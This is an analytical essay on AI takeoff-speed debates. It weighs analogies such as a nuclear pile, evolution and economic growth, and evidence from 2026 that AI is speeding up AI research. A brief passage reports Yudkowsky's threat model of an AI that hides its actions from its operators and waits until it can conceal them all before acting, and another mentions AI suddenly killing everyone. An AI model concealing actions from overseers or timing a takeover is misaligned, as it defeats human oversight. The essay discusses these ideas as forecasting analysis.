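- **GDP.** They use it to measure change, although a cheap new technology can transform the world without adding much to GDP.
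- **Trade.** They study exchanges that benefit both sides, and pay less attention to cases where the stronger side does better by killing the other and taking its property.

His own argument about equilibrium combines two lessons from economics. One is that the amount of work worth doing is not fixed, so a larger workforce need not make labor less valuable. The other is that products get cheaper as companies make more of them. If AI workers are both labor and a product, making more of them lowers their cost without using up the demand for them, so people keep making more.

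Byrnes illustrated how fast such a loop might run with a cyanobacterium, a microbe that can copy itself in a day, but he left out the limits on its growth. A microbe that doubled every day for a year would have about 10¹¹⁰ descendants, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When a reader objected that shortages of chips and electricity could raise costs, Byrnes agreed that the loop would not continue forever. But he thought people or AIs would redesign products to avoid any scarce part, and pointed out that brains run on sugar, water and oxygen.

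Economists replied on both sides. Growiec, an economics professor who calls himself a doomer, wrote that his colleagues usually assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool in people's hands. He prefers to divide inputs into physical work and information processing, whether people or machines do them. Another economist thought the economists he knew were worse at grasping the consequences of advanced AI than people picked roughly at random. In a follow-up, *How Econ 101 makes us blinder on trade, morals, jobs with AI*, he complained that introductory courses still mainly teach that trade benefits everyone. He based this on two decades of learning and using economics and five years of teaching it, not on a study of the literature.

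Other readers thought the post was unfair. One pointed to the growing number of economists who work on transformative AI and said that skepticism about superintelligence is the usual view across universities, not just in economics. Another noted that a market can be in equilibrium today and still grow, as economists know. This reader thought economists and LessWrong users mainly disagree about what AI will be able to do.

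Byrnes accepted that economists were no more to blame than other professions. He thought computer scientists expect future AI to resemble the language models they work with, and military people expect another weapon. But he still believed economists' training contributed. In his view, they are so used to economies in which certain things never happen that, when AI would make one of them happen, they conclude that such AI is impossible.

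That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It consists of conversations and published remarks, and the economists who replied were LessWrong readers. Nobody compared economists with similar people who had studied something else. Restrepo's model also shows that an economist can take human-level AI as a starting point and analyze it with ordinary economic tools.

### Evolution as analogy and disanalogy

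Human evolution is the clearest example of an analogy that people can use whether or not AI resembles it. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, a short time in evolution, yet their abilities differ enormously. Yudkowsky, who described our ancestors in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* as having fallen up the stairs, inferred that improvements in intelligence can set off further improvements and produce a sudden jump.

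Christiano replied that evolution selects for surviving offspring, and that for most of its history it put little pressure on the abilities that later let people build a civilization. Once that pressure grew, those abilities may have improved steadily. But AI developers try to make their systems useful all along, so he saw no reason to expect the same late burst.

A third account supports a jump for a different reason. Our ancestors may have become good at learning on their own before they became good at learning from each other. Once they could share what they knew, their individual ability to learn would suddenly have become far more valuable. AI systems might also quickly become much more capable if they began to accumulate knowledge together.

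Yudkowsky and Christiano have each also used evolution in the opposite way. Yudkowsky stressed that evolution is very different from human thought, because people can understand why an idea works and apply it to many problems, while evolution tries small changes to what already exists. He concluded that ideas lead to further ideas much more easily than adaptations lead to further adaptations, which makes a jump in AI more likely. Christiano has treated evolution as a guide to what more computing power can achieve. He lists insects, small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans, with roughly ten times as much computing power at each step. This sequence suggests gradual progress.

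Yudkowsky treats both the similarities and the differences between AI development and evolution as evidence for a jump in capabilities, while Christiano treats both as evidence for gradual change. Each gives reasons, so they aren't necessarily arguing in bad faith. But the analogy can't help much in choosing between their forecasts if each would make the same forecast whether or not AI development resembled evolution.

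The ladder also depends on which animals it includes. African elephants have about 250 billion neurons and humans have about 86 billion, so a list ordered by neurons alone would put elephants above us. Most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. One could leave those neurons out, but the ladder would then no longer show what neurons in general can do.

### Picking a reference class to suit the answer

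People can also estimate different probabilities from the same record of economic growth, depending on which past cases they group AI with. Farming and industry both sped up growth many times over, so someone who groups AI with them should expect another great speed-up. But Hanson also observed that no single technology visibly changed the growth of world output between 1950 and 2003. If AI belongs with the technologies of those decades, which include computers and the internet, we should expect nothing unusual.

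The first class also leaves out every innovation that didn't speed up growth, because an innovation counts as a new growth mode only if it did. The class can help us guess how large the next speed-up will be if there is one, but not whether AI will cause it. Comparing AI with piles that went critical has the same flaw, since nearly every lump of uranium on Earth is subcritical.

People can find an analogy for almost any conclusion if they have enough to choose from. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy influenced internet policy and AI law.

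The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* that the popular phrase "outside view" makes this problem worse. It originally meant estimating a probability from how often something happened in similar cases, ignoring the details of the present one. Psychologists have good evidence that this method often improves forecasts. But Kokotajlo had heard people use the phrase for extending a trend, trusting experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a bias by guesswork, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He also found that people described one well-known model of AI timelines as both an outside view and its opposite, an inside view.

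Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class. He thought the others relied on the good reputation of reference-class forecasting without actually doing it. He quoted someone who said that we have to rely on the outside view because nobody has seen an AI takeoff. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the method works best when there are many past cases.

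He proposed dropping both phrases and naming the method instead. He thought each method was appropriate in some situations. He described an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, because the sample can be smaller and the similarities weaker. By that description, Hanson's growth modes and Yudkowsky's pile are both analogies, and calling either one an outside view makes it sound better supported than it is.

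### Why people choose different features

Byrnes's explanation, that people use the tools of their profession to understand a new thing, fits some cases better than others. Hanson trained in both physics and economics but chose economics as his guide to AI. Growiec and Restrepo are both economists, but they don't share the assumption that AI will remain a tool. Training probably affects which comparison people think of first, but it doesn't determine what they conclude from that comparison.

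A wish to warn or reassure could also explain some choices. In a book that argues for stopping AI development, the narrow margin in Fermi's pile supports the case better than the slow doubling time does. But motives are hard to establish, and they don't show whether an argument is wrong. A wish to reassure also seems an unlikely motive for Hanson, who used economic history to reach the alarming conclusion that the economy could double every few weeks.

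People sometimes focus on different parts of an analogy because they disagree about what matters. Hanson was interested in farming because the economy grew about a hundred times faster after it began. Yudkowsky was interested in it because settled life led to writing and to specialists who could spend their lives thinking about one subject. Hanson objected that writing could hardly have caused the faster growth, but as one reader pointed out, Yudkowsky hadn't said that it did. Yudkowsky thought writing and specialists mattered more than growth for understanding how thinking improves.

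Both men chose examples that followed from their theories, and both explained their choices. Michael Vassar, another commenter, found a case that neither theory handled easily. Small numbers of nomads, with few specialists, seem to have contributed a great deal to riding, archery and metalworking. Hanson suggested that nomads who lived by raiding farmers were specialized warriors. Vassar replied that many of them mostly herded animals.

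This third explanation best accounts for long arguments between informed people. It explains less well why a writer would never mention a well-known feature that is awkward for their argument, since someone who thinks delayed neutrons have no counterpart in AI can say so in a sentence.

### Can a metaphor change what people think without their noticing?

People might also select features without meaning to, because a comparison directs their attention. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested this in *Metaphors We Think With* by giving 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city and asking what the city should do. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The statistics were the same in both versions. Of the students who read the beast version, 74% proposed more policing or punishment,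 compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. Most of the rest proposed social reforms. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics.

In a second experiment, the reports differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was similar, at 71% to 54%. There was no gap when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. In another experiment, people chose which aspect of the problem to investigate further, and 40% of those who had read "beast" chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of those who had read "virus". This effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report, which suggests that the metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read after it.

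In a second set of experiments, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found an effect even when people chose from a list of policies. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) tried to reproduce it in four experiments, one with 253 people in the Netherlands and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 people in the United States. These experiments added a version that simply called crime a problem, and another without supporting phrases such as "defense systems have weakened".

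None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. On a scale from 0 for reform to 2 for enforcement, the averages in the largest experiment were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, reading about crime raised support for enforcement from 1.16 to 1.44 and from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever version people saw.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five policies was in the wrong category. Researchers had counted neighborhood watch programs as enforcement because people rated them that way in 2011, but by 2014 people saw them as closer to reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the programs to the reform category, people who read "beast" were about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement, both in Steen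 and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new one. With the old categories, people who read "beast" were slightly less likely to choose enforcement in the combined data.

An effect is not very convincing if it depends on how researchers classify one answer. Another experiment avoided this problem by offering only two answers, street patrols or better education. Of the people who read "beast", 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of those who read "virus". This 8-point gap is less than half the gap in the first study. Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points on the same question.

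A single metaphor probably has little or no effect on what people choose, so the word "explosion" is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement about takeoff, especially among people who have studied it for years. The experiment on what people chose to investigate is more relevant to this group, but Steen and colleagues did not repeat it. Someone who thinks of AI as a nuclear pile might look for thresholds, while someone who thinks of it as an economy might look up growth rates. Both could then cite real evidence without noticing that they had looked for it because of the analogy.

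### A check for selective use

A writer can check an analogy for selective use by listing all the important features of the source case, including the awkward ones, before deciding what they imply. For each feature, the writer can then say whether it carries over to AI and, if so, which fact about AI makes it carry over. The last step is to ask whether someone who disagrees with the writer could use the same list.

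Here is how the check might go for economic growth.

| Feature of economic growth | Use for a fast takeoff | Use for a slow takeoff | What would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth sped up after farming and industry | It can happen again. | Both changes took generations to spread. | How quickly companies can build and adopt AI workers |
| World output has grown steadily since 1950 | People did the inventing throughout, so this says little about AI. | Even computers did not change the trend. | How much research AI can do without people |
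| Ideas get harder to find | Enough AI researchers could more than make up for it. | Each advance makes the next one slower. | Returns to research when AI does the work |
| Research needs experiments as well as researchers | AI could choose better experiments. | AI would have to wait for results. | How well small experiments predict large ones |
| Population growth slowed when people got richer | Computers have no such limit. | A strong feedback loop can break unexpectedly. | Whether income from AI keeps paying for more computers |

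Both sides can use every row of the table, so a person who presents only the second column, or only the third, has not given a reason to prefer one forecast. That reason has to come from the last column, which lists things researchers can investigate in AI itself.

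## How much does the choice of analogy change the forecast, and what do the data show?

In 2018 Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles within one. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Even this slow takeoff would be far faster than any past growth of the world economy, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

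His main reason was that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and people would have found uses for it. Past technology seemed to fit this pattern. British output rose smoothly through the Industrial Revolution, and chess programs and ships improved steadily.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, put numbers into economists' research equations. They imagined that AI had taken over all AI research and asked how far AI could then advance through better software alone. The answer depended on how much research sped up when AI took over, the returns to research, and how much room for improvement was left. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of progress at recent rates would fit into less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years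 would.

| Forecaster | Main comparison | Forecast | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | A pile going critical, and human evolution | A jump far past human ability in weeks or hours | The abilities of one AI system |
| Hanson (2008) | Jumps between growth modes | A transition of a few years at most, then doubling every week to month | World output |
| Christiano (2018) | Smooth growth of economies and technologies | A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | World output |
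| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Research equations | Probably more than three years of progress in one year, but probably not more than ten | AI progress from better software |

Hanson and Christiano both argued from economic history, and Astral Codex Ten describes Hanson as a gradualist and Christiano as his successor, but Hanson's own figures would probably fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. The test requires output to double over a four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. Hanson wrote that the economy might be doubling every year within three years of the first unusual growth. Suppose the economy started with a doubling time of 15 years, and its growth rate rose by a constant percentage each year to reach that pace in three years, then kept rising in the same way. Output would grow by only about 63% in the four years before the first one-year doubling began,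 so Christiano would call it a fast takeoff.

### The analogy and the numbers put into it

Hanson's estimates of the next doubling time varied 160-fold within a single analogy, from 1.3 weeks to four years, depending on how many curves he fitted to the same data.

We can also hold the numbers fixed and change the analogy. Suppose AI takes over software research, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. If progress works like a nuclear pile with a constant k, every later doubling also takes a month. In the economists' equation, each doubling is a little shorter than the last if λ − β is 0.2, and a little longer if it is −0.2.

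| Model | Time to improve a thousandfold | Time to improve a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Research equation, λ − β = 0.2 | 5.8 months | 7.7 months |
| Pile with constant k | 10 months | 40 months |
| Research equation, λ − β = −0.2 | 20 months | 143 years |

Replacing the pile with either version of the research equation changes the time to a thousandfold improvement by about a factor of two. If the first doubling took a year instead of a month, every time in the table would be twelve times as long. The shape of the curve matters much more for a trillionfold improvement, which real software might never reach. Even then, the research equation gives both the shortest and the longest time, so the value of λ − β matters more than the choice between the equation and the pile.

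These figures don't show what share of the disagreement is about analogies, because the effect of each choice depends on the others. In this example, at least, most of the difference comes from the numbers. The analogy has more influence on whether people forecast one system's abilities or the world's output, and the same events could be fast by one standard and slow by the other.

### "One hour earlier"

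Christiano wrote in a 2018 essay that before we have incredibly powerful AI, we will have AI that is merely very powerful. In a point-by-point response in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that there was also an almost critical Chicago pile before there was a critical one, "one hour earlier." He expected that people could always look back and find a forerunner of any breakthrough, but that it might have come too late or done too little to matter.

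An hour of warning is roughly right for the last stage. Fermi's pile was still subcritical when the team went to lunch, and it went critical that afternoon. But the team had been adding layers for weeks, and the foil counts at layer 45 were already 32 times those at layer 15. The warning lasted an hour or several weeks, depending on how close to critical a pile must be before the warning period starts.

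Yudkowsky also remarked that the earlier piles had produced little net power. The critical pile reached only half a watt, so anyone tracking useful output, as in Christiano's test, would have noticed nothing that day. This supports Yudkowsky's view that output is a poor warning sign, but it also makes the pile a bad example of a sudden impact on the world.

Christiano's argument also assumes that a slightly worse technology has a slightly smaller effect, and Yudkowsky objected to this assumption in three ways. First, he argued that a few new ideas can break a trend, as when the program AlphaGo suddenly became much better at Go than its predecessors despite containing little new technique. Second, the world has thresholds, so an AI that can hide only 95% of its actions from its operators has a reason to wait, but gains a reason to act once it can hide them all. Third, an AI that redesigns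 AI could go from modest to extreme ability before anyone had put the modest version to use.

On this last point, Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre version would already speed up research, so progress would accelerate gradually.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could be describing the same curve. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely the year it goes from 66 to 200. The AI's IQ grows at a steady rate but its effects are abrupt, so evidence that AI improves smoothly on some measure cannot settle their disagreement.

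### Can a takeoff happen before output grows?

Yudkowsky told Christiano that he mostly expected the economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. In that scenario, the economy would not first double over four years, and economic statistics would not show a fast takeoff either. He thought regulation would limit the economic effects of weaker systems. For example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time if testing and approval take as long as before.

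Kokotajlo made a more general case against judging takeoff by gross domestic product (GDP). He cared most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Some AI abilities will speed up the economy after a delay, and others could bring about the point of no return after a different delay. He saw no reason to expect faster growth and the point of no return to arrive together, and thought the point of no return would quite likely come first.

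Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and Kokotajlo judged that world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Many societies had therefore lost control of their future long before growth sped up. He added that people should not rely heavily on such comparisons, since others might support the opposite conclusion.

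Output might even fall at first. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay cited research which found that technologies like steam engines, electric motors and computers can lower output for a while because businesses have to reorganize around them.

Christiano disagreed, telling Kokotajlo that companies can develop and release AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product. Each generation of AI could therefore raise output in the months or years before a much better one arrived. GDP is also a practical measure because people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether output has doubled. Kokotajlo wanted to judge takeoff partly by whether there were warning signs, how aware people were of the risk, how many groups had powerful AI, and how strange the world had become. He conceded that these criteria gave no precise way to decide who was right.

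So far, AI has improved much faster than economic output has responded, and most executives surveyed in 2026 had seen no effect from AI on their firms. The delays Kokotajlo describes would produce this pattern, but so would AI that is good at benchmarks and not yet very useful to most firms. GDP reasonably measures AI's past effect on the economy, but it isn't a reliable early warning of a takeoff.

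### How the incidental predictions of 2008 turned out

None of the four forecasts in the table can be checked yet. But Hanson and Yudkowsky made many smaller predictions in passing, and about fifteen years later a reader went through roughly 700 pages of their debate to compare these predictions. The reader used only that collection, to avoid choosing flattering examples, and left out predictions on which there was not yet strong evidence.

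The verdict was that Hanson probably did a little better. Depending on how one weighs the topics, the reader thought the result could be anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. Other readers disputed several of the individual scores:

- **Computing power.** Yudkowsky had expected little from running old methods on bigger machines, which is largely how modern AI began, so the point went to Hanson. One critic replied that sending today's research papers back to 2008 would have helped people there more than sending today's chips.
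- **Many small insights or a few large ones.** The reader favored Hanson, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A critic thought the difference was mostly more computing power and that the important ideas were few and simple.
- **Sharing what AI systems have learned.** The reader again favored Hanson, because developers can adapt one network's internal representations to new tasks. Critics would have given this one to Yudkowsky, since developers mostly train new models from scratch.
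- **Hand-coded knowledge.** Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to type human knowledge into a computer fact by fact. One critic thought his theory implied that today's neural networks could not work, and that the reader had interpreted him too kindly.

Another commenter suggested that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still argue about whether it came true after the evidence is in. That is harsh, but it is a good reason to give little weight to a narrow win.

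The reader also concluded that Hanson's policy of trusting only tested abstractions looked good, but two people and one book are a small sample. The predictions concern how people would build AI, and they don't test whether AI research has a critical threshold or whether the economy is about to enter a new growth mode. Hanson's guess that emulated brains would come first also looks worse now, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation.

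### Anthropic's progress doubles

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more directly relevant to takeoff. A small team spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

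METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

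Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

The doubling surprised even specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, and no other change in pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, but there could have been both a jump and a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user refitted the data and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fit well.

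### How much of it is due to AI?

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. It thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling progress through labor alone would require researchers to become about 3.5 times as productive. If the company increases computing power along with productivity, each only has to double. AI then deserves 55% of the credit for that doubling, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which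 agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

This matters for takeoff because self-sustaining acceleration means acceleration without more chips. If a company doubles its pace partly by buying chips, that part of the speedup shows that research responds to investment, which economists already knew. But the extra chips may be worth buying only because AI can now use them, in which case part of their contribution belongs to a wider feedback loop that includes the company's spending.

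Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backward from the pace of AI progress to estimate how much more productive researchers must have become. Overall capability depends on both software and training chips, so for it to improve twice as fast because of software alone, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess was about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

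The agreement between the two figures is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra assumes that AI's help with labor explains the whole speed-up. If the company also expanded its experiments faster than before, as Tadepalli suggests, labor could have risen much less.

### Time horizons and pretraining loss

METR's other measures also show faster progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. They doubled about every seven months in METR's original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. The best public models now have time horizons of 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

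Part of the difference could come from the tasks. In January, METR (2026) cautioned that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks were included, and that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Going from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months is a doubling every 4.2 months, so a speed-up is still likely even if 3.6 months is a little too short.

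The most dramatic figure comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

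The sevenfold acceleration may reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay, rather than a process like a nuclear pile going critical. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user pointed out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the break in the trend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have caught up quickly using computing power it already had. This account fits the observation in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A long delay makes the earlier slope too flat and the later one too steep. Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artifact.

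Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. AI therefore improved a great deal in years when the loss curve was nearly flat, and the sevenfold figure overstates how much overall progress has sped up.

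OpenAI's loss breaks its earlier trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and a second index do not break theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that the measures may also disagree because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

| Measure | Recent speed-up | What else could explain part of it |
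|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | About 1.9 times | A one-time jump with Mythos, or more computing power for experiments |
| METR's time horizons | About 1.9 times | A different mix of tasks |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | About 7 times | Two years of delayed work arriving at once, or a measurement artifact |

### What each analogy would have predicted

A feedback loop well below the critical value of k = 1 can account for a doubling of pace. By the 1/(1−k) formula, a k of 0.5 is enough to double the pace if AI had contributed almost nothing before. With a speed-up of 1.9 times, of which AI supplied 80%, k would be about 0.42. With Tadepalli's lower share, it would be under 0.3. These figures are only illustrations, because they assume that the pace has settled and that improvements do not get harder to find.

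The same doubling could also be an early stage of an explosion. Yudkowsky expected people to drive AI's progress until it reached a threshold, and a year of faster progress with people still involved is compatible with that. Such a year fits Christiano's view better, because he predicted a period in which AI would be mediocre at improving itself. We can't tell from the data whether that period will last long enough for a four-year doubling of the economy.

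Hanson's growth modes imply one steady pace followed by a faster steady pace. METR's graphs look like that, but fitting two straight lines joined at a break would give this impression even if the underlying curve were bending upward all the time. Epoch AI used a fairer test, comparing straight lines, with and without a break, against curves that keep accelerating, including quadratic and exponential ones. These shapes are hard to tell apart with only a year of data since the change at Anthropic and less at OpenAI.

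In the research equations, progress speeds up when AI first adds to the workforce, and the value of r affects only what happens next. Cotra points out that even holding progress at double its earlier pace takes more help from AI every month, because ideas get harder to find. A pace that has stayed high for a year therefore suggests that something has kept growing, which could be AI's ability, the number of chips, or both.

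We can also compare Cotra's tenfold estimate with Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of about 15% more productivity per index point. By dprkay's reading, Anthropic's index is rising by about 29 points a year. Even if the whole tenfold gain came in the past year, productivity would have risen only about 8% per point, close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated from older data. This check is rough because Anthropic's index may not match the public one point for point, but the faster pace alone does not put the loop above their threshold.

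Anthropic's safety policy contains a different kind of threshold that is easily confused with this one. The company's test is whether progress is, or soon will be, about twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already passed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed an early warning threshold. Both thresholds concern speed, but in Burtsev's model, money and chips can produce fast progress even when R is far below 1, and in Ord's chess example, the same progress can look steady on one scale and accelerating on another.

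Cotra calculated that if each speed-up leads to the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that time. Those are good reasons to take a short takeoff seriously, but whether each speed-up will lead to the next is disputed. Direct evidence would be AI progress that kept accelerating while a company's research staff and computing power stayed the same. Nobody has observed that yet, because the leading companies keep adding both.
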